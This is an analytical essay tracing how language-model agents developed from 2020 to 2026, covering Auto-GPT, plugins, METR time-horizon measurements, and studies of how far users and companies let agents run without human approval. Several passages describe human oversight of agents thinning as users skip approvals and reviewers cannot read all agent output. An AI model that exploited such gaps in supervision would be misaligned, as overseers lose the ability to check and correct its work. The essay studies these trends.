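In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, a programmer published *Ask a computer! A toy powered by GPT-3 and reckless abandon* (2022). A user asks a question about their own computer, and GPT-3 writes a short script to find the answer. The program runs the script, then gives GPT-3 the output to write a reply. Unlike in the 2020 shell example, the model receives the result and nobody approves the command. The programmer called the toy "ill-advised" and told people not to use it.

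Another developer connected ChatGPT to a real terminal and fed the results back so that the model could correct its mistakes. The developer concluded in *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?* that ChatGPT failed at complex tasks. It invented terminal output and often replied that it had no access to a computer.

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. A person still began each exchange, but with a plugin the model could decide to call an outside service, such as a travel site, and use the reply. OpenAI also offered its own plugins for browsing the web and running code, at first to a small group of users.

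A week later Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user gave it a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 then wrote its reasoning, a plan and a command, such as one to search the web, write a file or run code. The program executed the command and returned the result to GPT-4. The user had to approve each command unless they turned on an optional mode that skipped approval. Unlike ReAct's question-answering prompts, Auto-GPT accepted goals as broad as making money. In *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a forum reader described watching someone run it with administrator rights because it would not otherwise work on that person's computer.

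On 13 June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its developer interface, giving companies a supported way to connect a model to their own software. A developer lists their program's functions, and the model outputs the name of a function and the values to use. Before this, programmers had to extract commands from ordinary sentences, which failed whenever the model's wording was unexpected. The developer's program still executes the function, and OpenAI advised asking the user before doing anything with real-world effects, such as sending an email.

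### The lag from each starting point

The lags below are differences between calendar months.

| System | Date | Who took the actions | Months after GPT-3 interface | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell example | June 2020 | Program, after the user confirmed each command | 0 | −29 |
| Codex interface | August 2021 | Developer's program, at the user's request | 14 | −15 |
| WebGPT | December 2021 | Model, in a browser, to answer a question | 18 | −11 |
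| ACT-1 | September 2022 | Model, in a browser, with the user watching | 27 | −2 |
| ReAct | October 2022 | Model, on Wikipedia and in simulations | 28 | −1 |
| *Ask a computer!* | December 2022 | Program, with no approval | 30 | 1 |
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | Model, calling outside services | 33 | 4 |
| Auto-GPT | March 2023 | Program, with approval optional | 33 | 4 |
| Function calling | June 2023 | Developer's program, at the model's request | 36 | 7 |

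The shell example does not count as a first connection because GPT-3 never received the results. WebGPT, which came 18 months after the GPT-3 interface, meets the standard, although OpenAI built it and it only gathered information. A public program that pursued a user's goal with whatever tools it had appeared 33 months after the GPT-3 interface and four months after ChatGPT.

If connecting a model was trivial and people wanted to do it, outsiders should have built working loops in 2020. They had access problems, but 33 months is still a long time to write six lines of code. Most likely, a loop around the GPT-3 of 2020 accomplished too little to be worth publishing. Tallinn had a far more capable predictor in mind, so the delay does not refute him. A fairer comparison starts from GPT-4, the model Auto-GPT used. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and Auto-GPT followed 16 days later.

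Karnofsky's remark held up less well. He had largely withdrawn "neither easy" within days, and the early programs show that the temptation was real too. He could reply that he meant reasonable people, and the programmer who warned others against using his own toy program would support him. But OpenAI, which had staff who had thought about the risks, built plugins as a product. It opened access gradually and kept some human checks, which is closer to Karnofsky's later picture of people removing review step by step.

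### Capable models that wait to be asked

Gwern described the June 2020 experiments in a comment, during an argument about whether events had gone as expected. A commenter under *AGI isn't just a technology* had followed the debate about tools and agents since Karnofsky raised it, and had nearly accepted that tools tend to become agents. But the commenter wrote that language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency", and that alignment theorists had never predicted this gap between intelligence and agency.

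Gwern replied that the models had enormous agency. He said they wrote plans without being asked and could control robots with no special training. He cited the command-line experiment, the internet access that Google gave its LaMDA model, start-ups like Adept, and ChatGPT's plugins. He concluded that competitive and economic pressure was increasing the models' agency "exactly as predicted," because agency made them more useful.

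He meant the prediction that pressure would push tools towards agency, and the record up to 2023 supports it. His 2016 essay did not forecast how soon this would happen, so the speed of the first connections cannot confirm it. His 2021 comment did imply a very short lag, but he wrote it after people had connected GPT-3 to a command line. Auto-GPT is a better test of that comment, and it came as quickly as he would have expected.

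The commenter answered that they might understand agency differently. They said language models would use tools if someone provided them, but had no discernible drive to change the world. The models "react to stimuli, then go silent again". In this sense of agency, Gwern's list of connections does not show that the models were agents, since a model that waits for instructions is still passive when it has a browser. Auto-GPT does not settle the question either, because its goals came from the user.

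Karnofsky's default picture of advanced AI and Drexler's expert translator were both capable systems without drives of their own, although neither writer foresaw that imitating human writing would produce such systems. The complaint that earlier writers failed to predict the gap between AI tools and agents is fairer to Tallinn and Yudkowsky, who had argued that a very capable tool would be unstable or would have to work much like an agent internally.

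The post's author agreed that language models were "marvelously non-agentic" but expected this to change with a little time and human effort. The author added that nobody had argued tools would become agents instantly or automatically, and that Auto-GPT's failure on its first public try was a poor reason to expect similar programs to keep failing. The author was right about this, and Auto-GPT's release did confirm that people would quickly build such a program and give it broad goals before it worked. But its release could not show whether people would prefer an agent to a chatbot, because no agent available in the spring of 2023 was good enough to prefer. The author allowed that the advantage of agency might be huge, or so small that people would hardly use it.

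## How soon language-model agents became reliable enough to prefer

By the middle of 2023, anyone who could write a short program could run a language model in a loop, but hardly any of the resulting agents did useful work. Gwern had expected people to prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse", so the pace of change after 2023 depended on how long agents stayed considerably worse than tools, and at which kinds of work.

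### Agents at 15 percent

Researchers tested the first agents against people almost as soon as they appeared. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that people find simple but that require skills such as browsing the web, using software or reading an image. People answered 92 percent of them correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15 percent correctly.

Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had released a similar test, WebArena, in July 2023. They built working copies of an online shop, a forum, a code-sharing site and a tool for editing web pages, and wrote 812 tasks to be done on them. A script checks the agent's answer or the final state of the site. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed about 14 percent of the tasks, while people completed 78 percent.

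These agents were considerably worse on any reading of the phrase. In the earlier example, an agent whose failures do no damage breaks even at a success rate of 17 percent, and both scores fall just short of that. The example's numbers are invented, so the small gap means little, but the comparison suggests that few people had a reason to use these agents even for work where failure did no damage.

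By 2025 the scores were much higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 165 of the GAIA questions using two scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and call it in a loop. The best result was 64.8 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at about four dollars a question. The same model in the other scaffold scored 57.6 percent and cost more than twice as much, so the scaffold still mattered a good deal. The comparison with 2023 is loose, because the answers to these 165 questions are public and newer models may have been trained on them.

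Coding agents' scores started lower and rose faster. In January 2025 TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reported that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, had gone from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent in a year. OpenAI later found that models had seen some of the problems during training, so the scores probably overstate the agents' ability too.

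### How METR turns success rates into hours

A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates time horizons instead.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on every task six times and scores the results automatically. Finally it fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, which one can write as

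P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent time horizon is shorter, at h / 4^(1/k). tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which makes k about 0.8.

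The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January of that year.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
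| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | none reliable |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The mistake had inflated the figures for recent models by up to about a fifth, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. METR's February estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 was also made before the correction.

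The intervals widened because the models were failing too few of the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explained that METR needs hard tasks to set an upper bound on its estimate, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite, released a month earlier, as "now nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

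METR bases an agent's time horizon on how long tasks would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours or do two days of an employee's job.

### How fast the horizon doubled

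The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about 4.1 doublings (log₂(60/3.5)). The two models came out a little over 23 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 5.7 months. It then doubled four more times, to 16 hours, in at most 14.5 months, counting to METR's entry in May. That is a doubling every 3.6 months or faster.

The confidence intervals make the first of these figures quite uncertain. Each doubling took more than ten months if GPT-4 was at the top of its interval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the bottom, and less than four months if the reverse was true.

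METR uses many more models than two, and its doubling time depends on which years it includes.

| Models included | Old task suite | New task suite | Yearly growth on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The pace clearly picked up, but it is hard to say by how much. Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The 197-day figure also combines results from both suites, because METR did not retest the oldest models.

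Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Three of the 4.1 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in that range. Some of the fast growth since 2024 must also come from it, because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only five or six minutes.

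ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, questioned the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon estimate.

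METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated most of the human times for these tasks instead of measuring them. Even so, the pace had surprised at least one professional forecaster, who had expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40, and conceded early that year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was too low.

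### What the success rates were good enough for

The fitted curve provides a measure of competence for the earlier break-even formula, again assuming that a tool cuts an hour's work to 36 minutes and that a review takes six minutes. The last column below gives the longest repair time for which the agent still saves time on average. The calculations are rough and apply only to METR's software tasks.

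| Model | Estimated success on a one-hour task | Longest repair that still pays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9% | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 50% | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66% | About 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 80% | About 2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 89 to 94% | 4 to 8 hours |

The entry for Mythos Preview is based on an assumed 50 percent horizon of between 16 and 64 hours and an 80 percent horizon of four hours. The four-hour figure comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay by the author and investor Ramez Naam.

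By this estimate, an agent becomes worth using for harmless one-hour tasks when its 50 percent horizon reaches about eight minutes. GPT-4o was slightly below that in May 2024, and o1, which OpenAI released in full that December, reached about 40 minutes. Agents therefore became worth using for harmless software tasks some 14 to 21 months after the release of Auto-GPT. For tasks where a failure wastes five hours, they became worth using around the spring of 2026, if at all. Making a payment that would take 50 hours to recover requires 99 percent reliability, and METR does not report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

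Ordinary work is harder than METR's tasks. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. The table compares those rates with the break-even rates for three-hour and six-hour tasks, using the same proportions for tool and review time as before.

| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Break-even, harmless failure | Break-even, 1-hour repair | Break-even, 5-hour repair |
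|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 17% | 46% | 78% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 17% | 35% | 65% |

In March an agent was not worth using for the longer tasks even when failure was harmless. By October it was, and it roughly broke even when a failure took an hour to repair. But if checking takes 18 minutes for each hour of work, the agent must succeed 50 percent of the time to be worth using even when failures are harmless, and both October figures fall short. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) noted that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so assuming a short review may be optimistic.

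Success also varied by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the software that serves models to users. A badly launched run wastes expensive computer time, so an agent that fails about two launches in three is still much worse than a researcher with a good tool.

Naam argued that agents do far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He calculated that they reach 80 percent success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for vague instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured in human working time, and an employee who knows the code may need a tenth of the time a newcomer does.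 That would explain a factor of ten at most, so the benchmark tasks are most likely also easier because they are tidier.

An agent can also be dependable on some tasks even when its average success rate is low. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks it always completes can hand those over long before the average is high. More recently, OpenAI said its newest model answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

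### Prediction first, then reinforcement

Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. That argument suggested that language-model agents would be weak at first and improve faster once developers trained them on the results of their actions.

Up to 2023, most of the improvement came from training models to predict text. GPT-3 had a horizon of about nine seconds and GPT-4 one of 3.5 minutes, a doubling roughly every seven months. Developers also trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, but that taught it to write replies people liked and gave it little practice at finishing long tasks. Growth then slowed. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of five or six minutes, less than double GPT-4's. TIME described reports in late 2024 that making models larger was bringing smaller gains.

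Developers trained the next models, called reasoning models, on problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or code with tests. The model wrote many long attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that ended in a correct answer. Later versions could search the web or run code during an attempt, so training also rewarded them for using tools well. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind a similar model, R1. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025).

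The horizon went from about six minutes to 40 in the seven months between GPT-4o and the full o1, and then to two hours with o3. This fits the intelligence argument, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because scaffolds also improved in that period and most of the first jump lies in the range that Fithian found easy.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had taken a different view in 2023. He accepted that people would build agents and that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits. But he argued that a developer can adjust a network trillions of times on fixed text, and could never do so by letting it act and waiting for a reward each time. He therefore expected most of an agent's intelligence to come from training on prediction. A trading agent built on GPT-4 would consist of an "intelligence forklift", which had used 99.9 percent of the computation, and a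 light adapter that made it act.

The gains of 2025 fit only part of this argument. Bengio and colleagues wrote that they had come largely without larger training runs, so the adapter was light at first. But Barak also held that intelligence rises with the computation spent on a model, and in 2025 a small amount of extra training on results added more than a great deal of extra training on prediction had the year before. Reinforcement learning may only have brought out abilities that prediction had put there, and nobody has produced a strong agent by reinforcement learning without a pretrained model underneath. This hardly matters for the question of pace, because the useful agents appeared only after both kinds of training.

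Gwern's argument held up better than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, but for language models the tool came first by several years. Gwern's own example, AlphaGo, began by imitating human players and surpassed them through self-play, which is close to what happened with language models. Neither essay led readers to expect that prediction alone would produce a system as capable as GPT-4.

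Gwern also seems to have been right that a model trained on results gives better answers even when it takes no action outside the computer. Between January and October 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10 to about 25 percent. But o1 is an agent only in Gwern's broad sense, in that it chooses its next line of reasoning. By Karnofsky's definition it was still a tool, though a better one.

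So far the advantage is largest where a program can check the answer. Some of METR's November tasks required judgement. METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, but more slowly. Faisal reported that METR rated the best designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly below it.

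Automatic tests make an agent's code easy to review and also supply the rewards that improve the agent, so Gwern's two arguments for agents apply best to the same jobs.

### Competence or incentive

Companies were spending money on agents and trying to sell them before they were reliable, which is strong evidence that the delay between Auto-GPT and agents worth using came from the agents' limitations rather than a lack of demand. Adept, the start-up behind ACT-1, raised 350 million dollars in March 2023, before any agent worked well. The start-up Cognition presented its agent Devin as a software engineer in March 2024. That October, Anthropic let developers use Claude to operate a computer's screen and keyboard, but called the feature experimental and error-prone. OpenAI released a web-browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025.

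A lack of competence explains the delay better than a lack of incentives, which agrees with Gwern's condition. If incentives had been missing, we would expect capable agents to sit unused while developers worked on something else. In software work, agent products instead arrived first and became competent later.

But incentives did affect how quickly agents became competent. Until about 2024, a laboratory could improve both its chatbot and its agents by training a larger model on more text. Reinforcement learning on long tasks was less proven and required new training environments. Developers had less reason to invest in it while training on text prediction was still bringing large gains, so the success of the tools probably caused some of the delay in agents. Better chatbots also raised the standard for agents, so an agent had to perform better in early 2024 than in 2023 to be preferred.

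## How far people handed decisions to agents, and where they kept them

By 2026 agents were reliable enough to be worth using for some kinds of work, which made it possible to test Gwern's claim that competition would push people out of the loop. If he was right, users should have stopped approving agents' steps soon after the agents became good enough, starting where mistakes did little harm and review was slow. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the most detailed records of what users did, but both companies sell agents and choose which figures to publish, and most of the users they observed were writing software.

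### From approving steps to interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands for its user. By default, it asks permission before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied hundreds of thousands of Claude Code sessions, using Claude to classify them so that nobody had to read users' conversations. The paper also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other developers had built on Claude.

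People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Everyone in this comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so the heaviest users reached that level within five months. Part of the rise may come from cautious people quitting before their 750th session, and part from users changing a default they never liked.

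Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction to the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more correction.

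The median unattended run lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, the researchers argued that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. They had better evidence from their own colleagues, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

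This suggests that people, or at least programmers, delegated less to agents than the agents could handle. How much less is unclear, because METR's time horizons don't measure how long an agent could run unattended.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Among the actions of other developers' agents, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. The overall figure was 73 percent, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most on the most complex tasks and that human oversight is more valuable there. If both observations are right, people were least involved in the tasks where their oversight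 was most valuable. The most likely reason is that people don't want to approve 300 steps one at a time. Gwern's argument implies this, because keeping a person in the loop becomes more burdensome as the number of steps grows.

### People plan, agents execute

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions, which a count of approvals doesn't show. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. For example, the owner of an online shop might decide that customers should be able to print a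 return label and leave everything else to the agent.

Drexler expected people to hand over tactical control and keep strategy, but he did not settle who would make the decisions in between. In programming, people quickly handed most of those in-between decisions to the agent. Claude made 30 percent of planning decisions, a substantial share for a product whose users still typed about four prompts per session.

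How much people delegated depended partly on what they knew. An instruction from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert about twelve. Novices achieved success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people of intermediate skill or better. These comparisons are between people doing similar work of similar value, so the differences probably aren't just the result of experts choosing easier tasks. In the economic argument, reliability is a property of the agent, but here it also depended on the user. The same agent may be worth using for an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, but not for her new assistant.

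How much people delegated also varied by product. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared the same kinds of output across products. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The gap in autonomy remained when the researchers compared sessions on the same model. People who open a coding agent to write a blog post may be unusually keen to delegate, but the comparison still suggests that a change of interface can increase delegation without any improvement in the model.

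These studies probably understate delegation, because the study of 400,000 sessions left out non-interactive runs. Figures for the programs that businesses build on Claude are harder to interpret. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business uses through its developer interface as automation, compared with about half of uses in its chat product. By February 2026 the business share had dropped sharply, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which attributed the drop to a change in how workflows were classified. Claude Code had by then become a large part of that traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that count as separate tasks, as Anthropic (2026) explained in the March edition of the index. The drop is therefore poor evidence that businesses took work back from agents.

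### More output than anyone can read

Inside the AI companies, agents came to work more hours than people. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that until June its research staff's agents ran for less time in total than the staff worked, but that by mid-August they ran 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, agents' hours passed people's in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August the agents employees directed interactively worked six hours for every human hour. In the company's research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

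People stayed involved as agents took on longer tasks. In the months before September, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figures also have different denominators, so an agent can lead a quarter of the work and still need help with most long tasks.

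Claude spent around 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would shorten such sessions by only a fifth, while removing the wait would make them five times as fast. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead described the 80 percent as a share of the delays in a session, which would make the gain from removing the wait smaller.

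This is the pressure that Tallinn and Gwern described, and the company had strong reasons to give in to it. Employees mostly responded by running more agents at once and supervising each one less closely. Sessions spent setting up, directing or monitoring other agents rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring. When a user is busy with five other agents, one waiting agent delays little work, which weakens the case for removing the user altogether.

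Their supervision was bound to become less thorough. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who reads a tenth of it has delegated the rest, whatever the company's rules require. Like Gwern's drone overseers, Anthropic's reviewers had too much to oversee, because the material grew much faster than their numbers.

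In an August 2025 survey, 132 Anthropic engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their work, mainly tedious jobs, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Anthropic also reported, from company records from around the same time, that the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed a person had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. Engineers were therefore using agents in far more of their work than they were willing to hand over completely.

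### How many organisations used agents

AI companies' use of agents is a poor guide to other organisations' use. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations between 4 May and 8 June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. The report defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. "Scaling" means that an organisation has gone beyond experiments and pilots.

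| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, smaller organisations | about 22% | 22% |
| Some positive effect of AI on operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

An organisation counts as scaling if it does so in a single department, and the figures come from employees' answers, so two people at one company could answer differently. In 2026 no more than 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any one department. While 47 percent were scaling chatbots across the organisation, about 20 percent were scaling agents. More than three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbots were still more common at work than agents, as Karnofsky would have predicted.

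Official statistics are broader and less informative about this question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) put the share at one in five American companies, and two in five in the information sector. These figures don't isolate agents, so a firm that uses a chatbot to edit letters counts the same as one whose agents run a warehouse. The McKinsey figures are higher partly because 36 percent of respondents worked for organisations with over a billion dollars in revenue, which are rare.

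Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, but coding agents are a counterexample. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic, and Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a piece of software because it could build the same thing with agents. Whether agents were late therefore depended heavily on whether someone had programming or the whole economy in mind.

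Even in computing, much of the possible use had not happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but people used Claude for only 33 percent. This gap overstates how much work remained for agents, because the 33 percent excludes use of other companies' models and the 94 percent includes many tasks that a chatbot could speed up.

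Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share of organisations with any effect on profit did not change in a year when large firms quickly expanded their use of agents. This fits poorly with Gwern's economic argument, which requires delegation to be profitable. The 6 percent of respondents whose organisations gained most were over three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents in most departments. Gwern would expect this, but the group had only 92 respondents, and well-run firms may be better at both making money and adopting agents.

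Firms also overestimated their own speed. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent said it had, and 39 percent expected it to do so within the next year. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thought the limit was increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. If she is right, better models would not speed up adoption much.

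### From bug fixes to patient records

The break-even calculation implied that agents would first take over work where failures cost little and results are quick to check. Anthropic grouped the million sampled actions into clusters and asked Claude to score each cluster from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Some of its published examples follow.

| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
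|---|---|---|
| Move reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploy bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitor email for urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Check whether computer systems are healthy | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The order fits almost perfectly, which is suspicious because Anthropic picked these examples for scoring especially high on either risk or autonomy. Any list made that way tends to show one falling as the other rises, just as wealth and height would look like opposites in a list of people who are either very rich or very tall. Anthropic also found few clusters anywhere in its data that combined high risk with high autonomy, and several of the riskiest seemed to be security tests. But few actions were risky at all, so that finding is only modest support for the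 pattern.

Software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field reached more than a few percent. This overstates software's lead, because fixing a program takes many small actions and answering a customer takes few. The fields were closer together in McKinsey's survey. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, IDM's summary of the survey, puts IT departments first at 12 percent, followed by knowledge management at 11 and software engineering at 10, with manufacturing last at 3 percent. Software's smaller share here may reflect that many organisations write little software of their own. Knowledge management mostly means finding and organising a company's documents, where a wrong result wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so its high position also agrees with the calculation.

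In customer service, agents that sorted incoming requests scored above 6 for autonomy. Sending a complaint to the wrong department does little harm, and the department will notice the mistake. Autonomy scores were lower in AI research, where a poor experimental design can go unnoticed for weeks. This helps explain why people intervened in so many of OpenAI's long tasks.

Trading is unusual because people seem to give agents a lot of autonomy despite the financial risk. PPC Land's report on the March edition of the Economic Index listed automated trading among the growing uses in which a person is largely absent, and the cryptocurrency agents in the table also had a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. A trade can be very costly, but so can delay, and a trader can cap the loss by limiting the agent's budget. Shoppers can usually wait. In *Economists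 can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild separated an agent that searches for a washing machine and presents the options from one that also completes the purchase, where a misunderstanding does far more damage. The economists he was answering expected people to adopt agents first for high-stakes decisions, because those involve the most searching and reading. He found that convincing as long as agents assist people within existing ways of working, but expected tiny purchases, too cheap to be worth anyone's attention, to become important once firms had redesigned their markets around agents. High stakes therefore give people a reason to ask agents for advice, but also a reason not to let them pay.

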